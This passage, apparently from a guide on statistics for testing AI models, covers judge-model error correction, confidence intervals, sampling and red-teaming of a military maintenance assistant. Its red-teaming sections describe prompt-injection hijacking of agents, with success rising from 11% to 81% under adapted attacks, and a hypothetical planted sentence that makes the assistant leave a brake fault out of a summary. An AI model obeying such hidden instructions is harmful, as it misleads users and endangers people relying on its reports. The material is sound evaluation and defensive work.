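Judge models can also mislabel complete answers as refusals. FitzGerald and colleagues found many such errors when they used a judge alone, typically because the violent subject matter had triggered the judge's own safety training. They therefore search each answer for phrases such as "I can't" and use the judge only when they find one. This prevents many of the errors, but evasive answers without any of the phrases are counted as proper answers.

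Any two of the three judge models gave the same verdict on 98.6% to 99.4% of these answers. This agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are right, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. The team leaves a direct comparison with human labels to future work.

### Correcting a judge's errors

If experts have measured how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, a tester can correct the judge's reported failure rate. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures, wrongly flags 5% of good answers and reports that 12% of answers failed. If the true failure rate is *p*, the reported rate is 0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 0.12 gives *p* = (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 8.2%.

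Among 1,000 answers, that means about 82 real failures, and the judge catches 74 of them. It also flags 46 of the 918 good answers, for a total of 120 flagged answers. An expert who reviewed only those 120 would find that nearly four in ten were good, and would never see the eight failures the judge passed.

The correction works only if the judge's error rates were measured on answers like those in the test. A judge that rarely misjudges one model's short replies may do worse on another's long ones. The correction is also unreliable when failures are rare, as the WARBENCH figures illustrate. The published percentages fit a sample of 13 lawful plans and 14 unlawful ones. GPT-5.4 Pro wrongly flagged one lawful plan and missed one violation, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged no lawful plans and missed two violations.

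In the main study, the judges found violations in 8.0% of Claude Opus 4.6's decisions. If GPT-5.4 Pro had been the only judge, correcting that figure for its error rates would give a true rate of about 0.4%. If Claude Opus 4.6 had been the only judge, the corrected rate would be 9.3%. Neither number is an estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's true violation rate, because the study used a majority vote of three judges. Most of the gap between the two numbers comes from a single lawful plan that one judge flagged and the other did not.

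The maintenance plan has the same problem, because it requires 98% of repair instructions to be correct. Suppose the assistant meets that standard exactly. A judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers would report a failure rate of 6.7%, and a commander who relied on that figure would reject the assistant. Correcting for the judge's errors gives the true rate of 2%. But if the judge actually flags 4% of good answers, the corrected rate would be 3.1%, and if it flags 6%, the corrected rate would be 0.8%.

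Experts would have to check about 1,800 good answers to estimate the false-alarm rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. The whole plan produces only 1,200 answers, of which 300 are repair instructions. At three minutes each, experts could score all 300 in 15 hours, so the tester would not need a judge for them. A judge is more useful for the report summaries. It can check each summary against a list of known safety faults, and experts can then review the summaries it flags and a random sample of those it passes.

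## Statistical confidence: what a score says about untested cases

The 300 repair answers come from only 100 questions, and mechanics will ask thousands of others. Even if experts score every answer correctly, the tester still has to work out how far the score applies to untested questions.

The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The tester treats the test set as a sample of that population.

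Benchmark accuracy is enough when the test set contains every question the model will need to answer. An example is a test that covers all 200 safety-critical torque values for a brigade's vehicles. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the similar example of a driving theory test whose questions are public. But most test sets contain a few hundred of the many thousands of questions that people might ask, and are useful only as evidence about the rest.

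The percentage of correct answers is usually the best estimate of both quantities, but the uncertainty around it differs. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, one model is better at the benchmark questions but might not be better at another set.

### More runs cannot replace more questions

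A score is uncertain partly because some questions are harder than others, and partly because the assistant may answer the same question differently on another run. Statisticians measure each kind of variation with a variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that the assistant answers question *i* correctly. The variance between questions, *B*, is the variance of these probabilities. The variance within questions, *W*, is the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). A question adds the most to *W* when the assistant gets it right half the time, and nothing when the assistant always gets it right or always gets it wrong.

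The standard error is the typical distance between a score and the true value it estimates. For *n* questions with *K* runs each, the standard errors are:

- benchmark accuracy: √(*W* / (*nK*))
- generalized accuracy: √((*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*)

The formula for benchmark accuracy leaves out *B* because the questions stay the same each time the tester repeats the test. Miller (2024) derives the formula for generalized accuracy in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* by treating the questions as random draws from a large, unseen population. In a large enough test, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time, so testers use 1.96 standard errors as the 95% margin of error.

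For example, on a test of 200 questions, the assistant might always answer 144 correctly, always get 24 wrong, and get the other 32 right half the time. Its accuracy would be 80%, with *W* = 0.04 and *B* = 0.12.

| 95% margin, in percentage points | One run | Five runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | ±2.8 | ±1.2 | 0 |
| Generalized accuracy | ±5.5 | ±5.0 | ±4.8 |

Running these 200 questions five times more than halves the uncertainty about the model's accuracy on them, but barely changes the uncertainty about its accuracy on all other questions. Asking 1,000 different questions once each produces the same number of answers, but cuts the margin of error for generalized accuracy to 2.5 points.

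Testers sometimes treat 1,000 answers to 200 questions as if they were answers to 1,000 questions. In this example, they would report a margin of 2.5 points instead of the correct 5.0. To avoid this mistake, they can average the five runs of each question, find the standard deviation of the 200 averages and divide it by √200. This calculation covers both kinds of variation without separating them. To calculate a margin for benchmark accuracy, testers need an estimate of *W*, which requires at least two runs.

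Miller's rule is to stop adding runs once *W*/*K* is much smaller than *B*. In the example, *W*/*K* is 0.013 after three runs, about a ninth of *B*. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language-teaching skills, had 1,000 tasks with three runs each, and differences between tasks accounted for 85% to 92% of the variance in its scores. Unlimited further runs would have narrowed its margins of error by less than a tenth. Repeated runs help more when a tester compares two models on the same questions, because the difficulty of the questions then largely cancels out.

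Setting the model's temperature, which controls its randomness, to zero removes the variation within questions, but Miller explains that it can increase the variation between them. Suppose the model's chances of answering correctly on a true-or-false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1. *B* is then 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. At zero temperature, the model always gives whichever answer it considers more likely, so *W* falls to zero but *B* rises to 1/4. The total is unchanged, and extra runs can no longer reduce any of it. It makes sense to test at the temperature that mechanics will use.

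### Mixed models in plain steps

The NIST report also recommends a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model. Statisticians in other fields use it routinely, but AI evaluators seldom do.

1. Convert each probability to log-odds. An 80% chance of success is odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so adding to them can never produce a probability above 100%.
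2. Give each language model an ability and each question a difficulty, and set the log-odds of a correct answer equal to ability minus difficulty. A model with an ability of 1.39 has an 80% chance on a question of average difficulty, 60% on one that is a unit harder and 92% on one that is a unit easier.
3. Assume that the difficulties follow a bell curve. Then find the abilities, and the width of the curve, that best explain the pattern of right and wrong answers.
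4. Average the predicted probabilities over the whole curve to get generalized accuracy. This step is necessary because the average of 60% and 92% is 76%, not the 80% that the model achieves on an average question.

The method is called "mixed" because it treats the abilities of the named models as fixed quantities and the difficulties as random draws from a population. "Generalized" refers to how it handles right-or-wrong results, not to generalized accuracy.

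Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, its accuracy estimates were close to the simple averages but had narrower margins of error.

A mixed model's extra precision depends on extra assumptions. In the example of 200 questions, the assistant always answers 144 correctly and never answers 24 correctly, so the spread of difficulty across questions looks nothing like a bell curve. A mixed model that assumed a bell curve could give a narrow margin around the wrong figure. NIST points out that the method includes some ways to check its assumptions, and a tester should use them before relying on the narrower margins.

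Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond had higher estimated difficulties for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' own difficulty labels were only weakly related to these estimates. Either people and models struggle with different questions, or the labels were poor. Either way, a sergeant's opinion about which repair questions are hard may be a bad guide to which ones the assistant will get wrong.

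Tasks with similar average scores can have different splits between *B* and *W*. A set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard: "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models changed their answers to the same question more often on the logic task, while their results varied more from question to question on the penguin task.

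Suppose each task has 100 questions and a total variance of 0.14. For penguins, *B* = 0.12 and *W* = 0.02, while for logic, *B* = 0.06 and *W* = 0.08. With one run, the margin is 7.3 points for both tasks. Ten runs reduce it to 6.8 points for penguins and 5.1 for logic. A tester with these results should write more penguin questions, but could reduce the logic margin somewhat just by repeating the existing questions.

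### When the test is small

The rule of 1.96 standard errors relies on the normal approximation, which treats test scores as following a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 small tests of models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

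That shortfall is an average over models of every accuracy from 0 to 100%, and the approximation is worst near the ends, where safety thresholds usually are. An assistant whose true accuracy is 98% will make no errors on about 13% of 100-question tests. In those tests the normal interval runs from 100% to 100% and misses the true value, so it can contain the true value in at most 87% of tests.

With 98 correct answers out of 100, the normal interval runs from 95.3% to an impossible 100.7%. The Wilson interval, one of the replacements Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 93.0% to 99.4%. It includes every accuracy at which a score of 98 would not be surprising, with the standard error calculated from that accuracy instead of from the score. It takes one line of code and does no worse in large tests, so there is little reason to keep the normal approximation for a simple right-or-wrong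 score.

Bayesian methods are the other replacement. They start from a prior, which states how plausible each possible accuracy was before the test, and update it with the results. If every accuracy was equally plausible beforehand, a score of 98 out of 100 leaves about a 33% probability that the true accuracy exceeds 98%. That probability is less reassuring than the raw score, but a commander who requires 98% accuracy may find it more useful than an interval.

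HiBayES, a method and software package from Britain's AI Security Institute, combines Bayesian statistics with the same family of models that NIST uses. It is meant for small tests. The Institute's *HiBayES* page says that a single task for an advanced system can cost hundreds of dollars to run, so evaluators often can't afford a large sample. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) say in *HiBayES* that their approach gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

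Partial pooling estimates the score for each group using results from related groups as well as its own. Suppose the maintenance assistant answers 5 of 8 crane questions correctly, or 62.5%, and about 92% of the questions on trucks, tanks and generators. With only eight questions, the low score could be bad luck. If the other equipment families are similar enough to cranes to give their average the weight of 20 answers, the pooled estimate for cranes is (5 + 18.4) / (8 + 20), or 84%. With 50 correct out of 80, the same calculation gives 68%, because the crane results now carry more weight than the other families' average.

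The pooled estimate of 84% is better than 62.5% only if cranes resemble the other families. If the search fails because of the new crane manual's layout, cranes are different, and pooling will hide most of the problem. A tester with eight results should treat the pooled figure as a reason to ask more questions about cranes.

| Method | Main assumptions | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average with normal margin | Independent questions, a large test, a score not close to 0 or 100% | Margins are too narrow in small tests |
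| Wilson interval | Independent questions, each simply right or wrong | It ignores groups of related questions |
| Generalized linear mixed model | Difficulties follow a known shape, and the tester has identified the groups | Margins are narrow but misplaced if the shape is wrong |
| HiBayES | A similar structure, plus a prior for every unknown quantity | With few results, the prior and the pooling largely determine the answer |

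HiBayES is flexible enough to help with awkward data. When the institute applied it to GAIA, a test of general assistants, models solved many of the tasks either every time or never. A version of the statistical model that allowed for this fitted the results better than one that didn't. But someone has to choose between such versions and check that the software has converged on an answer, which is hard for a programme office without a statistician. For a test with one assistant and a few hundred separate questions, the Wilson interval is usually enough.

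### The same average, different reliability

An accuracy of 90% can describe very different systems. If an assistant has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly on any run, the chance that all five runs of a question succeed is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If it always answers the same 90% of questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong, all five runs succeed for 90% of questions. Real systems with an average of 90% fall between these extremes.

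*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the name pass^k for this measure, the probability that *k* runs of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. For two runs, it equals the squared accuracy plus *B*. In the example of 200 questions, that is 0.64 + 0.12, or 76%, and for five runs it is 72.5%. The average matters to a mechanic who asks a question once, while pass^k matters more to the owner of an agent that must order the right parts every morning.

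Princeton University researchers told NIST in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that failures on a fixed set of tasks allow targeted remedies, while unpredictable failures do not. An army could, for example, forbid questions about a manual that the assistant always misreads. But repeating a question can reduce unpredictable failures too. If each answer is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, asking three times and taking the majority gives the right answer 97% of the time. Repetition doesn't help with questions that the assistant always gets wrong, or after an agent has already taken an action such as placing an order.

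The same group measured reliability directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks, GAIA and a simulation of airline customer service. Models that could solve a task often solved it on some runs but not others, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Over two years of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more.

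Their consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, and four out of five score 0.36. Five failures also score 1, so the score should be read alongside an accuracy figure. The airline benchmark had only 26 tasks after the team excluded those with known errors, and they used a single set of supporting software for each benchmark, so the broad pattern is more trustworthy than the position of any one model.

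Running a task five times can't directly show how often 20 runs would all succeed. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes a method that estimates this from how success rates vary between tasks. In the paper's tests, estimates from five runs per task stayed close to results from 80.

### Failures too rare to appear

A test that finds no failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If a system fails at rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the upper bound at 95% confidence, which is approximately 3/*n*. For 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%.

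A brigade that asks 1,000 repair questions a month would still get nearly ten wrong answers if the error rate were just under 1%. The tester needs 2,995 trials without a failure to lower the bound on that rate to 0.1%. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent. The maintenance plan has 100 repair questions with three runs each, and if all 300 answers were correct, the bound would not necessarily be 1%. If the assistant's failures depended entirely on the question, the repeat runs would add no information, and the bound would be about 3%, the same as for 100 trials.

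The plan is therefore flawed. It sets a threshold of 98% for repair instructions, but even a perfect score on 100 questions can't rule out an accuracy of 97.1%. To show at least 98% accuracy with 95% confidence, the assistant must answer 149 different questions without an error, or 236 with no more than one. The tester should have calculated this before anyone wrote a question.

However, a 149-question test that allows no errors would often fail a good assistant. One with a true accuracy of 99.5%, well above the threshold, would have a 47% chance of passing. With 500 questions, the tester could allow four errors and keep the same protection against passing a bad assistant, and the good one would pass 89% of the time.

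Engineers in other fields aim for failure rates too low for this kind of test to confirm. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and a standard for industrial safety systems that requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. Confirming even the industrial figure this way would take nearly 300,000 trials without a failure. Aircraft engineers meet their target by analysing the design and duplicating critical parts. No such analysis is available for a language model, so protection against a rare fatal error has to come from outside the model, for instance from a mechanic who checks the cited page.

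### Paraphrases and other near-copies

An easy way to reach 1,000 test prompts is to write 100 questions and have a language model reword each one nine times. These prompts are much less informative than 1,000 separate questions, because an assistant that gets one wording right will probably get the others right. The correlation *ρ* measures how closely results agree within a group, such as a question and its rewordings, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical results. With groups of *m* prompts, the effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, which survey statisticians call the design effect.

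With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the design effect is 5.5, so 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 182 independent ones. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is 5.8 percentage points, while a tester who ignored the groups would report 2.5. Adding paraphrases hardly helps, because fifty wordings of each question would make 5,000 prompts, equivalent to only 196 independent ones.

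Correlations in real tests vary widely. Miller analysed a mathematics test of 250 questions, each asked in ten languages, and found a standard error 1.9 times the naive one. That implies a correlation of about 0.28, and that the 2,500 prompts were equivalent to about 700 independent ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

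*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used school mathematics problems made by changing the details in a template. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, confidence intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only about half the time. The correlation between results on problems from the same template was 0.74. For programming tasks from the same software project, it was only about 0.04, so a tester can't assume that a correlation measured on one benchmark applies to another.

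Testers can estimate the correlation from the results of earlier tests. Qiu found that published results from as few as three earlier systems were enough to plan the programming test for a typical new one. The maintenance tester could use the old 200-question test to estimate how strongly results are correlated for questions about the same manual. If the correlation is high, 100 questions from 50 manuals will give a more precise score than 100 questions from five.

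Testers still need paraphrases to find out whether wording matters. Rabanser and colleagues gave each model five rewordings of every task and found that sensitivity to wording differed substantially between models. For the overall score, the simplest correct treatment is to average each group of ten and analyse the 100 averages.

### Test questions are seldom a random sample

All these calculations assume that the test questions are drawn at random from the questions that matter, but they almost never are. Experts write them, or developers collect whatever is available. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling (using the cases that are easiest to get). Miller himself describes the population behind his formulas as hypothetical.

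This is a serious objection. When experts write 200 clear, complete questions and the assistant scores 80%, the margin of 5.5 points applies only to other questions that the same experts might have written. If mechanics type half-sentences and the assistant gets 65% of those right, the calculation would not have predicted the drop. A larger test would be worse in one respect, because it would put a narrower margin around the same wrong number. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* makes the general point that larger question pools and tighter intervals reduce the error in estimating performance on the benchmark's own kind of question, but do not show whether the result carries over to the conditions of use.

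Besides its questions, a test usually samples only one set of instructions, one document search and one interface. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied 22 agent benchmarks using a statistical mixed model that included the software around each language model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the benchmarks ranked complete systems with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. For the underlying models, with the software allowed to vary, reliability was between 0.15 and 0.84, and even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10. An army faces this lower reliability when it relies on a model's published score but runs the model with its own document search, and adding benchmark questions would help little.

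The best response is to draw a real random sample wherever possible. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) describes researchers who want a language model to sort thousands of article summaries. They check its work on a random subset and use the result to decide whether it can handle the rest. The sample comes from a known set of documents, so the margin of error can be read literally. The same is true if experts check 200 random questions from the 4,000 that mechanics asked in a month of trial use, though next month's questions may differ.

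Before any records of use exist, testers can at least weight each kind of question by how often they expect mechanics to ask it. If the assistant gets 95% of 100 part-number questions and 80% of 100 repair questions right, the plain average is 87.5%. If testers expect part-number questions to be three times as common as repair questions, the weighted accuracy is 91.3%, with a margin of error of about 3.8 points. In Qiu's study of programming tasks, choosing software projects with equal probability biased scores by 3 to 4 points, and weighting the tasks by difficulty removed most of the bias. But weights correct only for differences that somebody has counted, and they can't help with half-sentence questions if the experts wrote none for the test.

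A more modest defence of the margin is that it is usually a minimum, since it excludes the scorer's errors and uncertainty about whether the questions resemble the work. If an assistant needs 98% and the interval runs from 93.0% to 99.4%, the evidence is too weak even on the most generous assumptions, and the commander need not examine it further. An interval entirely above the threshold needs more scrutiny. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to justify how they chose their problems and, if the choice wasn't random, to discuss what that means for their conclusions. A test report can do this in a sentence or two by stating who wrote the questions and which kinds of real question are missing.

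Once a trial of the maintenance assistant makes it possible to sample workshop questions at random, the tester should use that sample to estimate overall accuracy. The tester still needs the experts' questions about dangerous repairs, because a random sample would include few of these.

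## Red-teaming: what a search for failures can show

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system produce dangerous errors and follow up whatever works. Suppose five testers spend a day on the maintenance assistant and get a dangerous answer in 60 of 300 attempts. That 20% can't be taken as the rate of dangerous answers in ordinary use, because the testers dropped lines of questioning that produced good answers and pursued those that produced bad ones. A more skilful team might have succeeded in 60% of attempts, while mechanics asking ordinary questions might get a dangerous answer to one in 200.

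The useful result of the day is the 60 examples. A single one can disprove a supplier's claim that the assistant never invents a torque value. The examples also show how the assistant fails. It may, for instance, read the wrong row when a table continues on a second page. Testers can then draw a random sample of questions about such tables and measure how often this happens. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of red-teaming to find examples as an "existence proof", which can reveal problems nobody had thought of but does not measure how common they are.

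A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the searchers may have been unskilled or stopped too early. A record of their failed attempts helps. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes using an AI model to look for security flaws in Firefox. The logs showed many attempts to get past the browser's defences by a route that an earlier design change had closed. These failed attempts were evidence that the change worked, which a list of confirmed flaws would have left out.

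### Why success rates are hard to compare

The attack success rate that red teams often report is usually the share of goals the attackers achieved, not the share of attempts that succeeded, and they may have had many tries at each goal. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for an older one. The new method was scored on the best of 392 responses per goal, whereas the older method had only one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time.

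Scoring errors can also make equally vulnerable systems look different. In an example from the same paper, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and a judge model scores 80% of the answers from each system correctly. But it raises more false alarms on one system and misses more failures on the other, so the measured attack success rates are 60% and 46%. The requests may also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that another study had written to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, and found that only one clearly did, so a model that answered the others had not necessarily done anything wrong.

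A success rate is meaningful if testers state the goals, the number of tries and what counts as success, and measure the judge's errors on each system. It might then show that an attacker with ten tries obtains a restricted record in 4% of cases. Testers could compare this figure before and after a repair, provided they try equally hard both times. The commander still couldn't use it to estimate how often mechanics will get wrong answers.

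### A crowd of military clinicians

In the fall of 2024, CDAO ran a red-teaming pilot in military medicine with the technology nonprofit Humane Intelligence. According to the Department of Defense's official release, *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* (2025), more than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the armed services and their medical university. They compared three popular language models on two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot, and produced over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases.

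The participants were volunteers who made up realistic cases instead of using patients' records, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025). The organisers hid the models' identities to prevent bias. A spokesperson said the findings included bias related to demographics but disclosed little else. The department does not appear to have published a fuller report.

The 800 findings show that clinicians who looked for problems in these uses found many apparent ones, so a hospital would have had good reason to investigate before adopting any of the three models. The total can't show how often the models failed, because the release doesn't give the number of conversations the participants held. There was one finding for every five conversations if each participant held 20, but only one for every 25 if each held 100. Neither figure would be a failure rate in a clinic,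 where doctors aren't trying to provoke mistakes.

The release also does not state how many findings were duplicates, how many would have harmed a patient or how many concerned each model. Eight hundred findings could describe 800 different faults, or 100 faults reported by eight people each. The release calls the findings "potential", so it is also unclear how many were later confirmed by experts.

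The rules of an exercise can also affect the total number of findings. Earlier in 2024, CDAO had run a contest with cash prizes for finding bias. *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, a winner's account (securingdev), explains that places in the final went to the first 35 researchers to submit five valid findings each. Filling those places would have required 175 findings, whether the model was biased in one answer out of ten or one out of 1,000.

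The department planned to turn the medical findings into benchmark datasets for evaluating future suppliers, and to use them in policy. CDAO was also writing a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises. The datasets are a sensible way to make a one-off search repeatable, but they could be biased against the original models. If a test contained only cases that model A got wrong, A would score near zero, while an equally good model with different weaknesses might score 90%. The datasets therefore also need cases chosen without knowing which models would fail them.

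### Estimating what nobody found

If two red teams search separately, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many failures each list is missing. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and software engineers have applied it to faults in programs since 1992.

Suppose team A finds 60 distinct failures in the maintenance assistant and team B finds 50, with 20 in common. Team B found 20 of team A's 60, or one third. If it also found one third of all failures, there are 150 in total. The general formula for the total is *N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each team found and *m* is the number both found. The teams know of 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 failures, so an estimated 60 remain unfound. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, recommends a slightly corrected version, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, which gives 147.

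The method assumes that all failures are equally easy to find, which is rarely true. In the table, the assistant has 50 obvious failures and 300 obscure ones, and both teams are much better at finding the obvious ones.

| | Obvious | Obscure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual failures | 50 | 300 | 350 |
| Team A found | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Team B found | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Both found | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Estimate from overlap | 50 | 300 | 150 |

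The teams' totals are the same as before, but 260 failures remain unfound instead of 60. Team B found one third of team A's failures, because half of those were obvious, but only one seventh of all the failures. Separate estimates for obvious and obscure failures would give the right total, but testers would have to know which were which. The estimate for obscure failures also depends on two matches. With one match it would be 600, and with three it would be 200.

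The estimate can also be too high. If team A searches only the truck manuals and team B only the crane manuals, they will find almost none of the same failures, and the formula will give an enormous number of hidden failures. Careless matching also causes errors. If testers treat every wrong torque value as the same failure, they may count 30 matches instead of 20, which lowers the estimated total from 150 to 100.

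When capture-recapture estimates are wrong in software inspections, they are usually too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were then substantially too low. An estimate from two red teams is best read as a rough minimum, provided the teams didn't divide the work.

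Two teams that search in different ways, such as one of mechanics and one of security specialists, should give a better estimate than two similar teams because they are less likely to share blind spots. An experiment on a related problem supports this. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used overlapping logs to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken, including those that no log had recorded. With two logs that lost records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of the system's final state, which missed different actions, raised this to 269. In other tests, the method failed without any warning in its output.

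The number of undiscovered failures is a poor guide to how often users will meet one. Sixty faults in a manual for a retired crane matter less than one fault in the truck manual everybody uses. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) uses reports from ordinary users to estimate the chance of meeting an undiscovered fault. If mechanics in a trial report 200 failures, and 10 of those are faults reported only once, the chance that the next report reveals a new fault is about 10/200, or 5%.

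On average this figure is slightly too high, which is the safer direction, but any single estimate can still be too low. In one of the paper's simulations with 25 reports, it equalled or exceeded the true chance only 53% of the time. The estimate also depends on reports from ordinary use. Red-team findings can't replace them, because how often a red team hits a fault depends on how the team searches.

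### An attacker who adapts

A mechanic who gets a wrong answer has usually done nothing to cause it and will ask about something else next time, but an attacker keeps trying until something works, then reuses it. Suppose one in 500 possible sentences would make the assistant leave a brake fault out of its summary if planted in a maintenance report. A test with randomly chosen sentences would show a failure rate of 0.2%. But an attacker who found one such sentence could put it in every report, and the assistant might then fail almost every time.

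A buyer who sees only how a model handles existing attacks can badly underestimate the risk. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent based on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks hid instructions in material that the agent would read. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model on one set of tasks and tested them on another. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings that the team had not designed them for.

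Attackers also succeeded more often when they could try repeatedly. Across five malicious tasks, their average success rate rose from 57% with one try to 80% with 25. If every attack had a 57% chance on each try, at least one of 25 tries would almost always succeed, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time while others were easy to repeat. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, so an average over all five would be a poor guide for an agency worried mainly about stolen files.

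More recent models still have this problem. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, though attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. Testers who try only attacks that worked on an old, weak model may therefore conclude too quickly that a new one is secure.

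To judge the risk from a hostile user, the commander needs to know how much skill and time a first successful attack takes, what the attacker could do with it and how soon anyone would notice. Limits outside the model can reduce the harm even when an attack works. For instance, if the maintenance assistant has no means of ordering parts or altering records, a hidden instruction cannot make it do either.

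### Experts, crowds and programs

Experts know which mistakes matter. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* describes an event where each table had at least one clinician and one computer scientist. Clinicians contributed realistic and ethically difficult cases, while the technical participants knew ways to test a model's limits. A review, *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reports that 20.1% of the responses were inappropriate and that about half of these contained invented content. Like the 20% in the maintenance example, this is a share of answers to prompts meant to make the model fail. But the organisers released their prompts and annotations, so outsiders can examine these failures, unlike those from the military pilot.

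A crowd brings a wider range of backgrounds and jobs than a small panel, which should help it notice bias against particular groups. Its reports also take a long time to check. If an expert needs 15 minutes to confirm each one, 800 reports take 200 hours, and many may be duplicates.

Programs can search for failures much more cheaply than people can. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) reports that the cost of human work limits the number and diversity of test cases, so developers increasingly use one language model to generate attacks on another. But a program could produce 10,000 versions of the same failure. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore counts distinct, confirmed failures per unit of time. It also measures how many categories of threat the failures cover, whether they recur on further runs and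 how much they differ from known ones. Experts check a sample for false alarms.

Automated searches used to be thorough in some areas and miss flaws in others, but that is changing. TechRadar reported that in Mozilla's work on Firefox, Claude Mythos Preview matched human experts in many ways at finding flaws that older automated tools had missed. Browser flaws are easier to confirm than bad advice, though, because a program can often demonstrate a flaw by triggering it. A program that attacks the maintenance assistant won't flag 300 newton metres as a dangerous answer unless it has the correct figure from the current manual.

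For the maintenance assistant, testers could start with an automated search and remove the failures that are easiest to find. Mechanics and security specialists could then search the same version separately, before anyone repairs it, so that the overlap between their lists is informative. Testers should repeat every finding several times to see how often it recurs. They can add confirmed failures to the tests for later versions, but should report those results separately from the score on ordinary questions.

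## Testing people and the system together

Scorers and red teams judge what the assistant writes, but the commander needs to know whether vehicles leave the workshop correctly repaired, which also depends on what mechanics do with the answers. Tests should therefore compare people doing the same job with and without the assistant.

A good model doesn't necessarily improve the work of the people who use it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. A later trial on patient care found a modest improvement.

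### Why a better model may not improve the work

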